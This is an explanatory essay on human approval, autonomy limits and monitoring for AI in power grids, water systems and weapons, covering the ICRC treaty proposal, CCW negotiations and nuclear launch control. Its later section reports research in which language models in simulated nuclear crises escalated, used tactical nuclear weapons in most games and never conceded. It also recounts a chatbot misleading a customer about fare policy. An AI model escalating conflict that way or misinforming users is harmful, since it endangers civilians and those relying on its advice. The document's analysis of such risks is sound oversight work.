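# Mandatory human control or monitoring after deployment: AI in critical infrastructure and military systems

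## What approval rules, autonomy limits and monitoring require

Utilities, transport operators and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse data, advise staff and, in some cases, control equipment directly. Governments can regulate direct control by requiring a person to approve the system's actions, by capping what it may do alone, or by letting it run and responding to harm found through monitoring. Most laws combine these methods. It remains unsettled which power, water, transport and weapon systems need approval or a fixed cap, and which need only monitoring after deployment.

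### One agent in three jobs

Suppose the same AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, does three jobs. It answers an airline's customers, opens breakers (switches that disconnect power lines) in an electricity control room, and fires interceptor missiles to defend an air base. In each job, it misreads its input and acts on the mistake.

Something close to the airline case happened in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's answer gave customers 90 days from the ticket date to claim the discount, but the airline's policy allowed no claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was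 responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, covering the overpayment, interest and fees. The remedy took fifteen months, but it left Moffatt roughly where correct advice would have. Few people would argue that an employee should have approved the chatbot's reply first.

An operator can, in principle, close a wrongly opened breaker again, but in the meantime power shifts to other lines, which also disconnect if they overload. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes how small disruptions in tightly connected infrastructure can spread into system-wide outages, often through electricity and communications networks. The damage therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the error. Two American projects use AI without giving it control of breakers. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* uses AI agents to help control-room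 staff analyse the grid. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot at California's grid operator that applies a language model to planned maintenance requests.

Nobody can undo a mistaken shootdown by an interceptor missile. In March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards Ali Al Salem Air Base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's preset criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The jet's identification equipment also had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute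 to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot system in the 2003 accident was not a modern AI agent, and people launched the missile. The accident is evidence that people can act on a machine's error without catching it, but not that they do better unaided. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, though all six aviators survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that the suspected shooter was another fighter jet.

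### Approving an action and being able to stop it

The usual vocabulary places a person in, on or out of the "loop" that runs from a machine's sensors to its actions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used these terms to sort robotic weapons, and they carry over to infrastructure with little change:

- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves that action.
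- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with no person able to intervene in time.

A supervisor needs to be able to intervene in time. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a supervisor at the screen, if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Official terms can obscure the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US military's directive on autonomous weapons uses "autonomous weapon system" for both.

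"Human in the loop" also has several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person supplies feedback for training. A company could truthfully claim a human in the loop because its staff label training data, but an approval rule needs a person who authorises consequential actions.

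Sharma and Pursiainen call the difference between being in the loop, where a person must approve an action, and on the loop, where a person can override it, the crucial distinction. It matters most when the person does nothing. If the agent in a control room proposes to open a breaker while the operator is on the telephone, the breaker stays closed under an approval rule, but under an override rule it opens and the operator finds out afterwards. Approval therefore tends to fail through delay, and override through actions that nobody stopped. Neither failure is always the safer one. If an interceptor needs approval and the operator doesn't respond, the incoming missile lands. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, accept delay as a real drawback of human review and would match the form of oversight to the level of risk, with supervision for low-risk systems and active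 involvement for riskier ones. That scheme works less well where the risk is high and the time is short, as with the interceptor.

Approval also has to be specific to the action. An officer who switches on a defensive battery for the night has authorised its operation but has not approved each shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses that once an autonomous weapon is active, its user does not choose the specific target and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike.

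A fourth term, **human in command**, describes the people who set a system's goals and limits. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list it beside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. In Sharma and Pursiainen's account, these people also set the rules of engagement and the thresholds at which the machine must hand a matter to a person. Usage varies, however, and Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the term with a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions in a clinical trial, which the definitions above would class as a human in the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, uses "over the loop" for a person with strategic oversight but no detailed control. Command in Sharma and Pursiainen's sense is compatible with every arrangement in the list, because someone has to set the goals and limits even of a machine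 that then runs alone.

### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

An **autonomy limit** is a fixed limit on what a system may do without a person, such as where it may operate, for how long, against which types of target, or how large a control change it may make. An **operating envelope** is the full set of actions that people authorise in advance for a system to take alone, and the conditions in which it may take them.

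In a water treatment plant, for example, engineers might let software adjust the chlorine dose, but only in small steps, between two values they have chosen, and while independent sensors agree. If any of those conditions fails, an ordinary controller takes over and an operator gets an alarm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) similarly advises operators to set safe operating bounds and thresholds for falling back to non-AI control. This voluntary guidance comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and its Australian counterpart. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines.

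Autonomy limits might allow a gun at an air base to fire by itself at incoming missiles within a fixed radius for two hours after an officer activates it. The ICRC wants the law to limit the types of target such weapons may attack and the duration, area and scale of their operation. It also wants the law to confine them to places without civilians and, where necessary, require them to destroy or disable themselves.

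Built-in limits can work when a human supervisor cannot intervene. A timer can disarm a drone after twenty minutes even if the enemy has jammed the radio link and the operator can no longer follow what is happening. A mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening past a certain point whether or not anyone is watching. A limit enforced by a separate controller or a piece of hardware is more reliable than an instruction to the AI, because it holds even if the AI misreads the situation or doesn't follow instructions. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international standards work on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI. They would accept a machine with no routine human involvement for tasks where people are too slow to act, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, provided that safeguards of this kind are in place.

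A preset limit depends on the foresight of the people who wrote it. The Patriot's classification criteria were also set in advance, and the British inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. People also disagree about whether a preset limit counts as human control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control when the weapon is in use, although it treats restrictions on targets as one of several controls that must work together. According to the ICRC, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has a legal duty to judge beforehand whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation, and can do so only if strict limits keep the range of possible strikes small.

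Autonomy limits and approval rules are easy to combine. The chlorine software, for example, could make small changes on its own but need a person's approval for large ones. CISA recommends such intervention points where AI changes the logic that controls equipment, because problems there can escalate before operators notice them.

### What monitoring can do afterwards

Approval rules and autonomy limits, like testing and certification, are **ex ante rules**, which someone must meet before a system is deployed or before it acts. **Ex post monitoring** is oversight after deployment, such as an engineer reading the records the next morning. The word "monitoring" can mislead because it could also describe a supervisor who watches live and can press a stop button, but that supervisor is on the loop.

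CISA advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell which of them acted. Auditors then compare the logs with what the law or the operator's own policy requires. Incident reports alert a regulator to failures so that it can warn other operators of the same product, and a recall removes the faulty version from service or requires its repair. Fines punish a breach even if no one was hurt. Liability requires the responsible party to compensate the victim, as Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care.

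Monitoring also leads to corrections. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot. After the loss of the Tornado and its two crew members, the British inquiry made twelve recommendations, and the commander who reviewed them added that the cockpit warning should work however the identification equipment failed. These changes could help only later crews.

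Few regimes rely on one kind of tool. The EU AI Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, sets conformity and documentation requirements for high-risk systems and adds monitoring and incident reporting once they are on the market. A single CISA guidance document covers testing, human decisions and audit trails. Almost nobody proposes to abolish logs or to have a supervisor approve every sentence a chatbot writes, but people disagree about which tool should be relied on to stop harm. A government that relies on monitoring for this accepts that some first failure will reach the public and expects it to be small enough to learn from.

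### Which infrastructure, and which functions of a weapon

**Critical infrastructure** means systems whose failure would seriously disrupt society. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities names eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. A sector is too broad a unit for an approval rule. For example, a water company's billing assistant is in the same sector as its chlorine controller, but only the controller can poison people. The AI Act uses a narrower term, **safety component**, which means a part whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

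CISA similarly distinguishes software that only reads data from the plant, such as a program that predicts when a pump will need repair, from software that directly influences control. In December 2025, it wrote that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

The ICRC defines an **autonomous weapon system** as one that selects a target and engages it, meaning applies force to it, without human intervention once a person has activated it. The definition excludes a drone that only navigates by itself and a missile that locks on to a target its user has already chosen. It includes a landmine, even though a landmine contains no AI, because the victim's step sets it off. It also excludes computer tools that recommend targets to a human decision-maker, so an army could rely heavily on AI in choosing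 whom to strike without using an autonomous weapon in this sense.

Autonomous weapons are already in service. The ICRC says armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a human operator who can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening with newer weapons.

### The positions and what divides them

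Campaigners and many states want binding limits on autonomous weapons. The ICRC seeks a treaty that would ban those that target people or have effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the concern to policing. Many supporters of binding limits ask for **meaningful human control**, which means people must understand and direct each use of force. The United States prefers to review and test each weapon under a standard of **appropriate levels of human judgment**, which varies with the system and does not require approval of every strike. For civilian infrastructure, the European Union's approach is to build human oversight into high-risk systems before they go into use. Others would let operators deploy AI more freely and rely on monitoring, penalties and compensation to correct what goes wrong.

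These positions differ on four questions. The first is whether human supervisors catch a machine's errors or, through **automation bias**, accept its output without enough checking. The second is whether a person has time to decide at all, since the Patriot crew had a minute and a power grid may allow milliseconds. The third is how much of the harm anyone can contain, repair or pay for afterward. The fourth is whether an inspector or a rival state could check that an operator follows the rule, since a weapon that waits for approval may look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

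## The case for binding limits on weapons

The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright and limit how armed forces may use the rest. The treaty would not require a person to approve every shot. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) says it wants to ban only the autonomous weapons it considers least acceptable. Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and a large group of states also want binding law, though the phrase "killer robots" can suggest a broader ban than the ICRC proposes.

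### Two bans and a set of limits

One ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A weapon can be unpredictable because of its design, for example if its software keeps learning after testing and so changes what it treats as a target. It can also be unpredictable because of its setting, since a program tuned to find tanks in open desert may behave quite differently among snow-covered lorries in a town. In either case, the officer who switches the weapon on cannot predict what it will strike, and so has no basis for judging beforehand whether the strikes would be lawful.

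The other ban would cover weapons that target people, such as a sentry gun that fires at any human-shaped heat source crossing a line, or a drone that searches for men carrying rifles. The ICRC would restrict rather than ban a munition that homes in on tanks, even though it will usually kill the crew, because the tank triggers it rather than a human body.

For the weapons that remain, the ICRC (2026) would allow only targets that are military objectives by nature. A tank, a warship or an air-defence radar serves a military purpose wherever it is. A lorry or a bridge becomes a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location, which can change within an hour. The ICRC would also limit the area, duration and scale of the weapons' use, and require that a supervisor be able to intervene and switch them off.

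Some munitions circle over an area and dive on any air-defence radar they detect. Without limits, one could circle for half a day over a city where the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital. Under the ICRC's rules, a commander might confine such munitions to a ten-kilometre square of open country, limit their flight to forty minutes, launch no more than three at a time, and keep a radio link so that an operator could call them off. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The operator would be "on the loop", supervising the munitions within these limits without approving each dive.

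A state could therefore comply fully with this treaty without ever putting a human in the loop. The disagreement with the United States is narrower than the slogans suggest, since American commanders also limit where and how long such weapons operate. The remaining dispute is over the two bans and whether the limits should be legally binding. The ICRC also argues that new rules would help industry by giving developers clarity and sparing them costly redesigns. That benefit depends on the big military buyers joining, because a manufacturer has little reason to design for a treaty its main customer has rejected.

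### Why supporters think existing law falls short

The laws of war require the people who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, to hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and to take feasible precautions, such as looking again before they fire. Supporters of a treaty argue that these duties require judgment about context, which a target profile cannot contain. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. A soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Destroying a bridge may gain almost nothing once the enemy column has crossed it, but a weapon launched two hours earlier still relies on the assessment made at launch.

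The United States and Russia answer that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the US government argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the treaty talks. The legal news service Jurist reported that Russia also contended that the existing laws of war govern these weapons. Their position has some merit. The law already forbids attacks with a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so a treaty against such weapons might add little, and banning those that can tell them apart would remove a tool that might spare civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine need not shoot first to protect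 itself, and could hold its fire until the target's identity is certain.

The reply works well for weapons that target radars, because radars give off recognisable signals and the weapon doesn't have to judge whether they are surrendering. For weapons that target people, it needs evidence that the weapon can recognise surrender, injury and ordinary civilian behaviour in the confusion of a battlefield, and neither government's case, as these outlets report it, includes any. If engineers one day produced that evidence, the legal argument for banning these weapons would lose much of its force. Supporters of a ban know this, which is one reason they also make a moral argument that would still apply if sensors improved.

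One argument for binding limits is about human dignity. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). They had asked in 2023 for bans and restrictions by 2026. Human Rights Watch argued at more length in its 2025 report on policing and war that a machine handles a person as a set of data points and cannot grasp what a human life is worth, so it kills without anyone recognising the victim as a human being.

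Critics reply that artillery shells don't recognise anyone either. They argue that a frightened conscript who fires at a moving shadow shows the person behind it no more respect than a sensor would, and that if a machine killed fewer bystanders, more bystanders would die if it were banned in the name of dignity. Supporters can answer that with artillery someone at least decided to shell that position at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill a person whom nobody decided to attack. This answer is stronger for a drone that roams a district for hours than for a gun that guards one minefield for ten minutes, because the gun's commander has in effect already decided to attack anyone who enters. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's line between people and objects, since the crew of a tank that a circling munition picks out by itself die with as little individual consideration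 as a rifleman would. Because a tank's status is stable and a person's is not, that line is easier to defend as a legal rule than as a moral one.

Supporters also fear that nobody would be held responsible for a wrongful killing. *Losing Humanity* argues that a commander may not have foreseen the strike, a programmer did not intend it, a victim would have trouble suing the manufacturer, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow had described much the same problem in *Killer Robots* (2007), and concluded that it is unethical to use a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for its actions. Criminal law adds to the difficulty because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and the doctrine that holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes applies only if a subordinate committed one.

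Defenders of existing law reply that the commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon, and that the state owes reparation for violations by its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty. Both points are right, and states endorsed the principle behind them in November 2026, when they approved an expert report stating that responsibility for using such weapons cannot pass to a machine. But this principle is little use to a prosecutor who must show what a particular officer knew. That is easier to show when the weapon has narrower bounds. An officer could have learned what was in a ten-kilometre square before sending a munition there for forty minutes, but could not have learned what was along a whole front before releasing a swarm over it. The accountability argument therefore strongly supports limits on area, duration and scale, but gives weaker support to an outright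 ban.

The last main argument concerns speed. If two opposing forces deploy weapons that respond to attacks by themselves, a faulty reading could cause one side's weapons to fire and the other's to fire back. The exchange could be well under way before either government knows that it has begun. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to write US policy on autonomous weapons, compared this in *Army of None* (2018) with the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by hundreds of points within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but two armies at war have no shared way to stop their weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, offers some support for this concern. It reports a wargame for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military,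 in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

A single wargame is weak evidence, and a real incident suggests the opposite. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Using machines can make it easier to avoid escalation when a clash harms no people. But people were controlling the drone, and Trump had hours to think. That time may disappear when weapons on both sides return fire automatically, and the ICRC's requirement of a supervisor who can switch the weapon off does little good if the exchange is too fast for the supervisor to stop. Limits on where and at what scale weapons can be used would help more, since they restrict how far fighting can spread after one mistaken shot.

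### The vote in New York and the veto in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to the convention, each on one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned them before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol. The parallel is imperfect, because armed forces already rely on autonomous air defences and had no such stake in blinding lasers.

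Member states of the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in CCW, 2025), and left open whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group's running draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), opened with a warning that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

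By August 2026 the ICRC was fairly hopeful. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) commended the draft elements for capturing much of the group's discussion and the areas where states had converged. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 parties to the convention.

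The experts adopted their report on 4 September. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the report defines these weapons much as the ICRC does and lists measures that states should take to comply with the laws of war:

- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- put appropriate limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation;
- make it possible, as far as feasible, to stop or disable the weapon;
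- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias in the people who use them.

This is close to the ICRC's second tier, but the first tier is missing. In a later working paper, the ICRC complained that the experts had not agreed on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. It said a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text. Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks and favours a treaty, called the September report heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

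The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which would set the experts' next task, then opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had circulated a plan in October for a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted one within a year, and argued that states should settle the open questions in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text, arguing that states can revise such a text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with the outcome, and a table shows the differences most clearly.

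| Mandate | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven-state proposal | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

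Before supporters of a treaty came to Geneva, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which needs only a majority, voted on 29 October for a resolution urging the convention's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) contains the warning that failure in Geneva would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a new count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The figure is much smaller than 163 because a state could vote for negotiations on an instrument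 without wanting the result to be binding.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first morning. States never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. Løvold describes how the proposed mandate was weakened on the last night. On Friday afternoon the draft still proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". This was replaced by an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was later dropped. At about two in the morning the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to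 agree to any negotiations.

Early on Saturday 21 November, states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts are to set out which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should put them into practice. They are also to consider whether the law needs codifying or developing further. They will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March, and for ten more in 2028. Their 2028 report, which they must also agree on by consensus, must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

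The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss have a point, because the experts' job has grown from listing elements to writing the instrument, and binding law stays on the agenda even though the United States argued against it. But the states that stopped a treaty mandate in November 2026 can stop a recommendation for a protocol in 2028 in the same way, and nothing in the new mandate makes that harder.

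Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. After CCW talks on landmines disappointed them, a group of willing governments wrote the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the convention, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The objection is that such a treaty binds the states that least need it. Japan said in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones and wanted the countries with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞, which finds this position reasonable, points out that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan without limiting its neighbours' weapons.

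The landmine treaty gives some support to both sides of the debate. It made a common weapon disreputable, and more than 160 states joined. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left it since 2025 because they think they may need mines against Russia's army, which never gave them up. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would face the same pressure in wartime. These weapons would also be harder to identify than mines, because a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

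### Who may decide to launch a nuclear weapon

The limit with the widest support among the major military powers is that a person, not a machine, must decide to use a nuclear weapon. Even governments that reject a treaty on drones accept it. In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control over nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia joined neither statement. Both are political declarations without definitions or means of inspection, so they show what governments think they should say in public but cannot prove how any launch system works.

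People who defend this limit usually begin with Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass the warning up a chain of command that had only minutes to respond, in a year when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. He had no authority to fire anything himself. Petrov reported a malfunction because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

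Petrov drew on his idea of how a real attack would look, which was not in the satellite data. A program that only matched sensor readings against a threshold would have passed the alarm on. But this is one case, and people remember it because it ended well. Petrov later said that he had been far from sure, and that another officer might have reported an attack. Twenty years afterwards, the Patriot crew in Kuwait also had a machine's warning and a minute to think, and they trusted the warning. The 1983 alarm does support a modest claim that fits nuclear weapons particularly well. A person adds a chance of catching an error, and even a moderate chance is worth a delay when the error could kill millions.

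Nuclear deterrence can usually tolerate the delay that human approval adds. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it gains little by automating a response within seconds. Requiring human approval is therefore easier to accept for nuclear weapons than for a gun that must stop an incoming missile. The hardest case is a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders and cut its communications. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow a retaliatory launch if its command had been destroyed. By most accounts, the system still left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

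American rules on human control of nuclear weapons have weakened. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2024, guidance issued with NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum on AI, forbade agencies to use AI to remove that human. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed in June 2026, rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance. This removed the explicit government-wide prohibition, though it did not order anyone to automate a launch, and under standing procedure the decision still belongs to the president.

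Two earlier texts remain. The 2022 review states the previous administration's policy, which a new review can replace. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Because that declaration is in a statute, a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it, but it includes no penalty or enforcement procedure.

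Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a firmer limit. Its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee approved the draft on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. When Liang wrote that summer, the bill's passage through Congress was uncertain, and the House committee's version was less extensive and more deferential to the Pentagon.

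Even if it passes, the ban will cover less than the guidance that Trump rescinded. It applies to the decision to launch and, as Liang quotes it, does not cover early warning. The committee also left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. In 1983, the machine was wrong about whether an attack had begun, and no one had delegated the launch to it. A president who personally orders a launch because an AI system falsely reports incoming missiles would comply with the Senate's text. The older guidance covered such reports because it referred to "informing" the president.

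Research on language models gives some reason to worry about the advice they give, as well as about giving them authority to act. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how three models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender through conventional fighting and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had chosen. Only some games had a deadline.

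Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type designed for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, even when it was losing badly; at most, models reduced the level of violence for a while. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when time was running out. In 86 per cent of the games, accidents escalated an action beyond what the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell whether the escalation was accidental or deliberate.

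These numbers are better evidence about the game than about how any government would act. Twenty-one games among three models are a small sample, and all three models now have newer successors. The ladder presented nuclear strikes as a series of graded options, which may make the lower ones look like ordinary moves. No one dies in a simulation, so a model could also be playing a ruthless leader because the scenario's wording encouraged it. Payne did not have a group of people play the same games, so there is no human result to compare with the 95 per cent. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did make such a comparison, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the national security experts broadly agreed, but they differed in many of the individual actions they chose.

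Other evidence still supports Payne's findings. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had five older models each run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. No government has proposed giving a chatbot the launch codes. The more likely risk is that a staff officer under time pressure asks one for options during a crisis, which the Senate's launch ban would still allow.

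## The case for judging each weapon by review and testing

In the United States, senior officials examine new autonomous weapons one at a time, using evidence from tests, and decide whether commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over them. The country does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Defenders of this approach think that a weapon's behaviour in realistic trials is a better guide to the danger to civilians than whether a person approves each strike.

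### Why a fixed rule could forbid the safer weapon

The laws of war already bind whoever orders an attack, as the US government argued in the treaty talks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war, applicable treaties and their rules of engagement.

Armed forces also have decades of experience with weapons that fire without approval of each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles, entered service in 1980 and can find, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew sets it to automatic. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.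 The record includes mistakes. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and hit the battleship Missouri, though nobody died. This history is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but a weaker one against the ICRC's treaty, which would allow both kinds of weapon within limits.

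A fixed rule might also forbid the more accurate of two weapons. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on a screen and sends a missile to its coordinates. By the time the missile arrives, the tank has driven off and a bus has stopped in its place. A simple missile hits the bus. A more capable one could detect that the tank has gone and break off or attack another tank nearby. A rule that a person must choose every target would allow the simple missile and could forbid the better one. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting weapons cancel strikes on their own but not pick new targets, so the example is a stronger argument against crude rules than against all rules. The example also assumes that the more capable missile works. President Trump's memorandum on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), asserts that AI can make operations more precise and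 spare civilians, but cites no trial results.

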